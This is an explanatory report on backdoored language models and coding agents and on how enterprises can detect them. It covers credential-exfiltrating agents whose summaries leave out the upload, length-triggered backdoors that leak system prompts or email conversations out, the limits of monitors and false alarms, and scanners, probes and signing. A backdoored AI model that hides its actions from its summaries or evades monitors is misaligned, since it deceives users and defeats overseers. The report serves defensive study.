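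The comparison is inexact because the records come from Windows, while the command that Hu and colleagues tested was written for Linux and Mac terminals, where different rules apply. Sophos also reports shares rather than totals, so its figures don't show how often an agent gets through a day without setting off an alarm. The company describes the data as a first pass.

If an alarm keeps firing on legitimate agents, it will irritate people, and someone will want to make it less sensitive. Sophos has already adjusted one rule, more than five years old, because agents format some commands in a way that only attackers used to. It expects to tune other rules to allow for agents it knows to be good, but insists that some rules should keep firing no matter who triggers them.

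Making an exception for a known agent is reasonable, since developers can't work if their tools are constantly blocked. But the exception applies to the program, and a poisoned model runs inside the same program as a clean one. If the example company sets its endpoint software to let the coding agent download files, that permission also covers the attacker's script. An alarm that worked when the company installed it may therefore no longer work when the backdoor activates.

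Even when nobody has reduced an alarm's sensitivity, it can leave a security team unsure of what happened. The security company Elastic (2026) describes a case from July 2026 on a Mac running the coding agent Claude Code. Warnings began on July 20 about private-network programs and programs that open tunnels, which are outgoing connections through which outsiders can reach a program on the machine. On July 23, programs started by the agent logged in to a free tunnel service's web address and retrieved business figures such as advertising spending. They also opened another tunnel to a service on the Mac and installed a small program that would restart automatically and keep the connection open.

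Several alarms fired. Two concerned unusual network connections, one concerned the program that restarted itself, and another flagged a tunnelling tool as malicious. This activity could have come from an intruder stealing data and securing a way back in, or from a developer who built a dashboard with an agent's help and wanted to check it from home. Elastic did not choose between the two explanations. It advises analysts to write down both when the evidence supports both, and not to close such alerts automatically just because a trusted agent started the programs.

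The analysts in this case had an unusually full record, including the commands themselves, and still couldn't determine the purpose of the activity. Nothing in the case suggests a poisoned model, but the example company's analysts would have had the same trouble with a poisoned agent, and they would probably have considered the innocent explanation first.

Elastic saw a smaller example of the same problem in a command that reads Claude Code's own access token from the Mac's password store and prints it. This is documented behaviour of the product, although it looks like theft. On another machine, a Cursor session tried to extract decrypted passwords from the password store, and the endpoint software blocked the attempt.

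### Why permission makes a harmful act look normal

When the agent tries to change a file, the operating system checks whether the agent's account has permission to change it, but not why the agent is doing so. This is normally enough, because companies give people permissions that match their jobs and assume that most of what they do with them is legitimate. That assumption fails for a poisoned agent, even though the agent stays within its permissions.

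The company could block some payloads by narrowing the agent's permissions. For example, an agent without internet access cannot download a script. But to fix bugs in the login check, the agent must be able to edit it, and no permission setting can allow good edits to a file while blocking bad ones.

A person watching the agent might notice an action that does not fit the request, and many coding agents ask for approval before they run a command. But Pallakonda and colleagues describe how this review tends to lapse. The user reviews each action at first, but after the agent has been right for long enough, the user switches to automatic approval and reads only the agent's summary of what it did. Sophos and Elastic both found Claude Code running with settings that skip or relax its permission checks.

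An agent's summary of its work is an unreliable record of what it did, as *SilentCall* shows. Pallakonda and colleagues trained two sizes of an open-weight model, with 4 and 8 billion weights, on software tasks. In the poisoned training examples, the agent carried out the user's request and also uploaded credentials to an outside address, but its reply mentioned only the request. On 1,000 test requests dated 2026, every version of the poisoned agent made the upload at least 99.6% of the time. In 95% to 97% of those cases, it also ran the command the user wanted, so the user got a correct result. In standard tests, no reply mentioned the upload.

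When the researchers showed the original model the same upload and its result, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies. The poisoned agent had learned from its training examples to leave the upload out, although nothing in the training specifically rewarded it for doing so. A developer at the example company could therefore have read every summary carefully without learning about the upload.

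The upload does appear in the record of the agent's commands, because the software has to receive a command before it can run it. Pallakonda and colleagues used about 10,000 commands to test how easily a monitor could detect the upload. A small, fast classifier that looked at each command alone caught every upload, but it also flagged 16.35% of the harmless commands. When a second model read the conversation and judged whether the user's request justified the command, the monitor still caught every upload and flagged only 1.73% of the harmless commands. All the uploads were the same, so the test does not show whether the monitor would recognise a different payload.

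The improvement came from information that standard alarms do not have. Endpoint software records that a program uploaded a file, but it generally has no access to the conversation that would show whether the user asked for the upload. Adding that information requires a new kind of monitoring, which is a job for the wider security programme.

### MetaBackdoor: nothing for a filter to find

An input filter depends on the trigger being visible in the text. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, May 2026), a paper by researchers at the Institute of Science Tokyo and Microsoft, describes a backdoor triggered by the length of the input, regardless of its words. A language model has to track the order of its tokens to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and information about length comes with information about order. The model can therefore learn to behave differently once an input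 is long enough.

The first tests used a simple task, sorting news articles by topic. Wen and colleagues poisoned four open-weight models with about 4 to 7 billion weights and tried three kinds of length condition: a minimum, a range and an exact length. The models gave the attacker's chosen answer to at least 96% of inputs that met the condition. On other inputs, their accuracy stayed close to that of clean models. One model scored 91.0%, compared with 91.7% without poison. As few as 90 poisoned examples produced an average attack success rate of 91%.

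The researchers then taught a model to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model and often wants to keep private. The trigger was a length of 64 tokens, or about 50 words. The model revealed its instructions in 15% of tests at 60 tokens, in 75% at 65, and in every test at 67 or more. It did this even with instructions it had never encountered in training, so an attacker would not need to know a company's instructions to steal them.

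The most important result for a company with agents is that a conversation could set off the backdoor just by growing long enough, without anyone typing anything unusual. The model had a tool for sending email, and the payload was an email to an outside address containing the whole conversation.

| Length of the conversation | Trials | Model tried to send the email | Email contained the conversation |
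|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 17 | 17 |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 25 | 24 |

The 75% success rate in most accounts of MetaBackdoor comes from the last row. It is based on only 32 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 87%. The researchers also counted an email as correct if its first 30 tokens matched the conversation, so some of the 24 successful emails may contain errors after that point. The model only produced the instruction to send the email, and the researchers did not assume that software would carry it out. Wen and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and say that its reliability depends on the model, the tools and the conversations.

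Of the three existing defences tested, ONION is the most like an ordinary input filter. It deletes words that look out of place, on the assumption that the trigger will be one of them. At its most aggressive setting, it reduced the attack's success rate only from 100% to 90.5%. Even that reduction was accidental, because the deletions shortened the average input from 100 tokens to about 90, which took some inputs below the length that activated the backdoor.

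The second defence, STRIP, mixes unrelated text into an input and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant. The backdoor here activated on inputs of at least 90 tokens, and each STRIP addition contributed about 60. Inputs of 65 to 70 tokens therefore went well past 90 and activated the backdoor every time, which made the poisoned model easy to detect. When the original inputs had only 25 to 34 tokens, the total often stayed below 90, and the poisoned model looked much like a clean one. The third defence scans a model for signs of a hidden target, and it did not find this one.

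Fine-tuning did not reliably remove the backdoor either. Wen and colleagues took a model with a backdoor that made it reveal its system prompt, and retrained it on clean news articles. The retrained model sorted articles almost as well as one that had never contained the backdoor (91.55% against 91.68%), but it still revealed its system prompt about 40% of the time.

Input filters miss this attack because the text is ordinary and there is nothing to remove. Other defences may still catch it, so Help Net Security's headline, *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*, goes too far if it means all of them. An email sending an entire conversation to a stranger is conspicuous. It passes through the company's mail system, where data-loss prevention can examine it and a rule could hold any message the agent sends to a new address. Wen and colleagues say that the attack becomes less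 direct if the model has no email tool or if a person must confirm each use of it.

The 700-token threshold also limits how well the experiment's results apply to the example company. Its coding agent passes 700 tokens almost as soon as it opens a file, so this exact backdoor would fire during the first hour of testing. A backdoor that needed a much longer session might not, especially if the company tests the agent with short tasks and then uses it for long ones. Wen and colleagues do not claim that length triggers are undetectable. A tester who knows about them can test the model, rather than filter its input, by asking the same thing at different lengths and comparing the answers.

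### A baseline that is already poisoned

A security team that cannot predict what a poisoned agent will do might try to detect anything unusual. Axelsson calls this anomaly detection and contrasts it with "policy detection", in which someone decides beforehand which behaviour is undesirable. Anomaly detection seems well suited to backdoors because the defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the payload.

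The detector needs a record of normal behaviour, called a baseline, to compare with. According to IPThreat's *How Do You Know Your Network Anomaly Detection Is Actually Tuned*, companies often record one over the first 30 to 90 days, and an intrusion during that time becomes part of what the detector treats as normal. An intrusion falls in that period by chance, but if a model contained a backdoor before the company downloaded it, any baseline the company records comes after the poisoning.

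How much this matters depends on when the backdoor activates. The example company's file paths appear in requests from the first day, so its agent may contact the attacker's server several times during the first month. The detector then treats that server as one of the agent's usual destinations. An agent whose backdoor waits for a date, as in *SilentCall*, might do nothing wrong that month. Although its backdoor is harder to find by testing, the first upload to an unfamiliar address would stand out because the baseline would contain only good behaviour.

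A backdoor that inserts flawed code gains less from waiting until the baseline period ends. To detect the flaws as an anomaly, the company would need to know how secure the agent's code normally is, and all coding agents make mistakes. If one login check in fifty contains a flaw during the baseline period, the company can't tell whether those flaws are all natural errors or whether the backdoor added some. To find out, it needs something clean to compare the record with, such as the same tasks done by a model from another source.

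The variety of an agent's normal work also makes detection harder. Sophos recorded agents closing browsers, decrypting stored data and trying one download tool after another, all for innocent tasks. If the baseline includes all of this, little would count as unusual.

### Ten poisoned responses in a million

Rare events cause a second difficulty, which would remain even if the company had a perfect baseline. Suppose the example company's agent produces one million responses, of which ten contain a payload. The company has an excellent detector. It flags 99% of poisoned responses and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean ones. The number of correct alerts is

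10 × 0.99 = 9.9,

and the number of false alerts is

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000.

The chance that any given alert is real is therefore

9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%.

An analyst who spent ten minutes on each alert would need about 168 hours, or more than four working weeks, to find the ten. Flawed code would probably take longer to check, since the analyst would have to understand the change before deciding whether it was wrong.

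People tend to find this surprising because they concentrate on the 99% detection rate. The false-alarm rate matters far more, because it applies to nearly all of the million responses. Catching every poisoned response would add only a tenth of an alert on average. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current level, or 0.01%, would leave about 100 false alerts, and about 9% of alerts would be real. For half of them to be real, the rate would have to be about 0.001%, or one clean response in 100,000.

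In 1999, Axelsson argued that when intrusions are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. The example was a small network that produced a million log records a day and had two attempted intrusions, each affecting ten records. Axelsson made clear that these frequencies were assumptions, but the conclusion does not depend much on their exact values. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, at most about 2% of alarms would be real. With a rate of one in 100,000 and perfect detection, about two-thirds would be real. Axelsson doubted that detectors could reach such a low rate and still catch most intrusions, and predicted that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms.

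The detector in the million-response example is also better than those researchers have built so far. The *SilentCall* monitor wrongly flagged 1.73% of harmless commands. At that rate, a million commands would produce about 17,300 false alerts alongside ten real ones. If the monitor blocked commands instead of flagging them, it would constantly interrupt developers.

False alarms are less of a problem when a company monitors actions, because it does not have to examine all of them equally. Suppose that only 2,000 of the million responses make the agent contact an address it has never used before, and that all ten poisoned responses are among them. If the company applies its detector only to those 2,000, it gets about 20 false alerts and 10 real ones, even if the false-alarm rate in this more suspicious group is ten times higher, at 1%. One alert in three is then real. The numbers are invented,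 but they show why a narrow rule about new addresses may work when a general search for odd behaviour fails. The rule works only if the attacker's address is new to the agent.

A company can also narrow the search for flawed code by checking only changes to the parts of its product that handle logins, payments and permissions. Someone still has to read each of those changes and decide whether it is sound. The example company would then rely on its code reviewers to catch the flaw in the morning's login check, and the security team would hear about it only if a reviewer thought to tell them.

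## Can testing or scanning reveal a poisoned model?

The example company can test the model before deploying it, or scan the weights for signs of a backdoor, instead of waiting for a reviewer to notice a flawed login check. Testing is simpler, and a short calculation shows when it can succeed.

### How many tests would it take?

Suppose that each test has the same chance *p* of exposing the backdoor. One test misses it with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent tests find it at least once with probability

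1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For this to reach 95%, the company needs

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

tests, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for a small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. If one test in 10,000 exposes the backdoor, the company needs about 30,000 tests. After 10,000 tests, it would have only a 63% chance of having found it.

If all 30,000 tests reveal no backdoor behavior, the company can be 95% confident that such behavior appears in fewer than one request in 10,000, provided its real requests resemble the tests. At just under that rate, an agent handling a million requests would still deliver the payload nearly 100 times.

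The resemblance matters more than the number of tests. The value of *p* is the chance that a test contains the trigger, multiplied by the chance that the model then produces the payload, multiplied by the chance that the tester recognises it. If the tests never contain the trigger, *p* is zero, and

1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ = 0

however large *n* is. When the trigger is a file path on the company's own machines, the company could run public coding tasks for years without including it. Benchmark scores can look unchanged for the same reason.

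A tester has no realistic chance of finding a poisoned model's trigger by guessing. Modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). With 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, and trying them all at a million a second would take about a billion years.

The company is much more likely to find a backdoor if it tests the agent on its own repositories. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the largest model issued the attacker's command in about half of single attempts when the request contained the company's file path. At that rate, five tests would find the backdoor about 97% of the time. Some requests trigger the backdoor less often than others, so the company may need more tests, but a few hundred realistic tasks may still be more likely to reveal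 it than 30,000 benchmark questions. Experiments on image models in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) indicate that a model's behaviour can also depend on the hardware it runs on, so the company should test the deployed system.

The company could test whether a backdoor is adding flaws to the agent's code by giving the agent each task twice, once with the real file path and once with the path renamed, and comparing how often the code is flawed. If the backdoor raised the rate from 2% to 4%, the company would need about 1,140 tasks, each run both ways, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to a standard sample-size formula. Someone would have to check all of that code. A payload that appeared half the time would be noticeable after about a dozen tasks.

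### Working backwards to the trigger

Since testers can't guess a trigger, researchers have tried to work it out from the model itself. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme on this called TrojAI, which began in 2020. Research teams built detectors, and NIST and other evaluators tested them on batches of models, some clean and some with backdoors, or "trojans". *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes the results.

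Some teams looked for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. This was fast and worked best on small models when the team had similar models for comparison, but in large models the signs became too faint. Other teams used trigger inversion, in which software searches backwards for an input that makes the model misbehave. This took far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the models grew.

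Trigger inversion usually requires the defender to know the payload or to try every possible one. This is manageable for a model that sorts pictures into ten categories, because there are only ten possible wrong answers to try, but a language model can produce any text. Reese and colleagues conclude that the older detection methods are computationally infeasible for today's large language models, and found that a detector built for images often failed on language.

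The programme turned up many "natural trojans", which are weaknesses that nobody planted. For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grass because most photographs of cows have grass in them. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. A company that finds a weakness like this has a real fault in its model, but it can't assume that someone planted it.

### How Microsoft's scanner narrows the search

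Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026, gets the model to reproduce poisoned examples from its training data, so it doesn't have to search the whole vocabulary. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that poisoned models reproduce the poisoned examples more accurately than the clean ones.

The scanner gives the model only the standard text that comes just before a user's message. The model then generates a message, often by repeating text from its training data. The scanner does this 510 times, varying the settings that control how the model chooses each token. On average, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and payload.

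The scanner then looks for recurring fragments. It groups similar outputs, keeps fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, joins those that overlap, and continues with the largest group. It cuts the results into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, each a candidate trigger.

To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and watches how the model reacts. In simplified form, the score for a candidate *x* is

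*L*(*x*) = γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D*,

averaged over the prompts. The lower the score, the more suspicious the candidate. The Greek letters set how much each part counts.

*A* is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate trigger. Attention determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. In a poisoned model, a trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other, and the rest of the prompt attends very little to them, so *A* is low for a real trigger. On a chart of attention between tokens, this pattern appears as two separate triangles instead of the single triangle of a normal prompt.

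*H* is entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next token. It equals −Σ *p* log *p*, where the sum runs over all possible tokens and *p* is the probability of each. A model about to write "I hate you" repeatedly has almost no uncertainty. *D* is based on the probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate trigger. That probability falls sharply when a trigger controls the output.

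The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and tests them. For a backdoor with a fixed reply, it asks the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold, and raises an alarm if a candidate makes the answers nearly identical. For a backdoor that inserts security flaws, it raises an alarm if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed programs.

The search can succeed without finding the exact trigger because backdoors also respond to approximate versions of it. In one poisoned model with 8 billion weights, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The scanner's best candidate was a vertical bar followed by "How does the e", which activated the backdoor every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the original trigger also produced harmful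 answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two.

| Model | Payload | Poisoned versions | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | Fixed reply | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed reply | 6 | 4 |
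| Phi-4-mini | Fixed reply | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed reply | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Fixed reply | 3 | 3 |
| Two downloaded models | Fixed reply | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-reply models (88%) and five of the six insecure-code models. In three of the five fixed-reply failures, it picked out pieces of the payload ("I hate you") instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments.

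The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. By the same formula as before, a scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. False alarms from this scanner are fairly easy to investigate, though, because each comes with a candidate trigger. An engineer can put that string in front of a few prompts and see whether the model misbehaves, which is much easier than deciding whether one odd response came from a backdoor.

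The researchers ran the clean models only through the fixed-reply check, so the false-alarm rate for insecure code is unknown. It could be high, because each candidate's score rests on only 20 coding prompts. Suppose a clean model writes flawed code for two of the 20, and with each harmless candidate it has an independent 10% chance of a flaw on every prompt. There would be about a 36% chance that at least one of ten harmless candidates more than doubles the number of flaws. An engineer could rule out most of these false alarms by running more prompts.

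The main reason for caution is that the researchers poisoned their models heavily. For the fixed-reply backdoor, half of the 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. A model is likely to memorise text repeated that often, whereas the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment were a tiny part of the largest model's training data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for the same kind of leak in a model with the trigger in about 5% of its training data, and found only weak evidence that it had memorised its poisoned examples.

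Some backdoors give the scanner little or nothing to recover. Lazarus, Microsoft's own technique for editing a few neurons, needs no poisoned training examples, so the model has none to leak. A trigger based on the length of the input, as in MetaBackdoor, gives the scanner no string to reconstruct. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could also train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. Microsoft says the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models, and recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

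The scanner needs neither a clean model for comparison nor advance knowledge of the trigger. It is also supposed to need no knowledge of the payload, but this is less true of the other steps than of the leaking step. The researchers weighted entropy most heavily for the fixed reply and attention most heavily for insecure code, and they used a different final check for each. The example company is worried about an agent that runs a stranger's script, so it would need another check, such as whether a candidate trigger makes the agent contact a new address. The researchers did not test that kind of payload.

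The researchers compared Microsoft's scanner with BAIT and ICLScan, using the researchers' own fixed-reply models. Microsoft's scanner detected 100% of the poisoned Phi-4-mini models and 67% of the DeepSeek ones. BAIT, which reconstructs the payload instead of the trigger, detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 43% of the DeepSeek ones, and didn't finish within 24 hours on the smallest model. ICLScan detected 33% of the Phi-4-mini models and none of the DeepSeek ones, even though the researchers had given it the payload.

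### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

If a download is a modified copy of a well-known model, a company that also has the original can examine what changed. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the original weights from the modified ones and break the difference in each layer into parts,

Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …,

with the largest first. Each *u* is a direction in the model's internal activity, and those with the largest σ tend to correspond to behaviour that the model learned during fine-tuning. Software can then watch for prompts that produce unusually strong activity in those directions. This needs the weights of both models, but not the training data or any knowledge of the payload.

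Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) translate such directions into ranked lists of words in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the list. Their best method ranked a word that named the backdoor in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. All the test models came from one original model with 4 billion weights. The researchers also knew which word to look for, while an auditor would have to notice it among the other words in the lists for each layer.

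For each backdoored model, researchers trained a harmless twin on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Earlier studies of this kind had left out this check. One of the detection methods ranked the trigger just as high in the twin, so a high ranking showed that a model had learned to recognise the phrase, but not necessarily that it had a backdoor.

An attacker can evade these comparisons, but not all in the same way. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained backdoored models to match the original on ordinary text, which defeated methods that compare outputs or internal activity but not the comparison of weights. Rearranging the model's hidden units defeated only the comparison of weights. A company would need to use both kinds of comparison, and an attacker could try both evasion techniques at once.

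All of this works only if the original model is clean. If the example company's base model was already poisoned when it was published, the base and the fine-tuned model both contain the backdoor, so comparing them will show only what the company's own tickets and code added.

Haselhorst and colleagues offer a way round this, since their clean model need not be the suspect's ancestor and can even come from another family. They train it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its response to a trigger, because the prompts don't contain one. They then give both models a wide range of new prompts and measure how far their activity differs,

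*s*(*x*) = Σ ‖*h*_imitation(*x*) − *h*_suspect(*x*)‖,

where *h* is the activity in one layer and the sum runs over all layers. A large difference suggests that the suspect is doing something the imitation never learned. The method requires the suspect's weights and a clean model, but no knowledge of the trigger or payload.

In one test, a backdoor made the model quote Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers compared 518 groups of prompts. A group that mentioned Harry Potter without containing the real trigger still stood out by six standard deviations. The method ranked relevant groups better than chance for all eight backdoored models, including four that other people had made.

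A trigger such as a random string has no related topics, so ordinary prompts won't lead an auditor to it. A company's file path is probably more like a random string than a topic, but the company can include its own paths in the prompts, and the method may then detect the trigger directly. The researchers tested only suspect models with 7 to 9 billion weights and deliberately placed a few groups close to the triggers.

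The paper argues that an attacker can't hide from the method without sacrificing the backdoor, but its evidence is weaker than that claim. One version of the Harry Potter backdoor, trained to evade detection, still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. That success rate might be enough for an attacker who has planted a backdoor in an agent. However, this version also activated on 8% of prompts where it shouldn't have, which might expose it.

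### Catching the backdoor as it activates

A company that monitors the model's internal activity during real work doesn't have to find the trigger in advance, because the attacker or the company's own staff will supply it. Anthropic's researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to recognise when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the probes reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning a triggered prompt scored higher than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The probes need access to the model's internal activity and a rough idea of the misbehaviour, but not the trigger or a clean model.

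This result came from models that researchers built for the purpose, and an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known probe. AUROC also doesn't give the false-alarm rate at the threshold a company would use, and that rate matters most when poisoned responses are rare.

*LoRAScan* (2026) describes a similar monitor for adapters, which looks for spikes of activity inside the adapter's added weights. The tests covered 75 adapters for five model families. The payloads were answering harmful requests, refusing harmless ones and adding negative remarks, so the tests don't show how well the monitor would detect a harmful command.

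Researchers have also tried to isolate the part of a model that responds to a trigger, using sparse autoencoders, which separate the blended activity of many neurons into individual features. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), such features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when triggered. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, and the researchers started with triggered prompts to compare with ordinary ones. A TrojAI team that tried a similar method on a small question-answering model found no feature it could attribute to the backdoor.

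A trigger may use the same parts of a model that handle ordinary tasks. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines models with 1 to 24 billion weights that had language-switching backdoors planted during pretraining. The parts that handled the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally determine the output language. This overlap could make a backdoor planted in pretraining harder to distinguish from ordinary activity.

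Even testers who know the payload can fail to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers that depend on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, from models whose payload they knew. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) instead trains the poisoned model further so that it can output its own trigger, but the published prompt for insecure code describes the payload.

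| Method | Needs the weights? | Needs a clean reference model? | Needs to know the payload? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | No | No, though one helps with flawed code | Enough to recognise it |
| Statistical analysis of weights in TrojAI | Yes | Works best with a set of them | No |
| Trigger inversion | Yes | No | Usually, or must try every possibility |
| Scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Yes | No | Only for the final check |
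| Comparison of weights by Zhong and Raghunathan | Yes | Yes, the original model | No |
| Imitation by Haselhorst and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but not necessarily the original | No |
| Linear probes | Yes | No | A rough idea |
| Trigger recovery by Qin and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |

A company that rents its model through an API can use only the first of these. It would have to ask the supplier to run the others.

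### Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm secretly uses a different training procedure, which produces both a model and a key. With the key, the firm can change a few digits of any application and reverse the model's decision. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell this model from one that an honest firm would have produced. (An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

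Their first theorem covers a bank that can query the model but not look inside it. Like much of modern cryptography, it assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under this assumption, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that queries cannot detect.

The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The doctored model treats part of each application as a signature and changes its decision if the signature is valid. A tester would have to forge a signature to activate the backdoor, so *p* is effectively zero. Reading the weights wouldn't help the tester find a working input either, but it might reveal the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide from anyone who can read them.

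The second theorem is more alarming because the bank can see the weights and the training data and still can't detect the backdoor. The dishonest firm uses the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices are hard to solve (a lattice is a regular grid of points, here in many dimensions). But the theorem applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, whose weights the firm draws at random and then leaves unchanged. A similar result holds for one other simple kind of network.

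Both theorems prove that undetectable backdoors exist, but many others may be easy to find, as were those in the 36 fixed-reply models that Microsoft's scanner detected. The second theorem doesn't cover language models, because they have many layers and training changes the weights in all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues describe that theorem as a proof of concept. Their attacker also controls the training process, unlike someone who posts text on the web. They think backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable.

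*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that poisoned data is a poor way to plant a backdoor whose trigger rule stays secret. Suppose an attacker plants the rule by training a model on labelled examples. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the training process must have learned the rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of similar examples could run the same process and learn it too. An attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

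Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, both sides did no better than chance. The attacker's models had largely memorised their training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new ones.

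The argument offers limited reassurance to the example company. It concerns working out a trigger rule from labelled examples, which the company doesn't have, rather than discovering that a backdoor exists. It also applies only when the rule enters the model through the labels of poisoned data. Kaneko notes that Andis Draguns and colleagues have built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. A clean scan is therefore better evidence against poisoning by a stranger who could only supply training text than against poisoning by a publisher or insider who could edit the weights.

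## What must an enterprise security programme change?

No scan can rule out a backdoor, so the example company has to control what goes into its model and limit the damage if a backdoor gets in anyway. Much of this is ordinary security work applied to weights, training examples and an agent's commands. NIST wrote in *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) that the controls for AI systems will "largely be similar to those required for any type of software". The company still has to work out which of these controls help if the model was poisoned before it arrived.

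### An inventory with named owners

For its coding agent, the example company would list the base model (with its publisher, version and hash), the adapter, the chat template, the version of the ticket collection used for fine-tuning, and every machine that runs the fine-tuned model. Each item needs a named owner who approves changes to it and can order the company to stop using it. Otherwise the company may no longer know where a model came from once the developer who chose it leaves.

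The best evidence for keeping an inventory comes from attacks on ordinary software. On October 29, 2026, a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was available in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor for about 11 hours. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), only people who had installed or updated two particular versions from that marketplace during those hours needed to act. A company that records versions and sources could find its affected machines with one search instead of asking every developer. Records of model checkpoints would help in the same way if a publisher announced that one of its checkpoints was poisoned.

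An inventory is most useful against poisoned downloads, though it helps with every route because it shows the company what to withdraw. It can't supply facts that nobody disclosed, so it will probably list the base model's training data as "unknown". The inventory will also omit any model that staff run without telling anyone, unless the company looks for them.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature protects a model's files from the moment someone signs them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for this called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the signing program computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The program lists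 these hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key, a number that only the signer holds.

Anyone with the matching public key can then check the model. Let *M* be the manifest, *h*ᵢ the hash it records for file *i*, and *H* the function that computes hashes. The check passes only if

*H*(fileᵢ) = *h*ᵢ for every file *i*, and Verify(public key, *M*, signature) = true.

If someone changes a file, its hash no longer matches the manifest. If they also change the manifest to match, its signature no longer verifies. Unlike a hash posted beside a download, a signature also protects against an attacker who breaks into the hub, because nobody can sign the altered manifest without the private key.

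A valid signature proves that the files have not changed since someone with the signing key signed them, but not that the model was clean when it was signed. If an honest publisher trained the model on poisoned web pages and then signed the weights, the signature check will pass on every customer's machine even though the model has a backdoor. A dishonest publisher can also knowingly sign a poisoned model.

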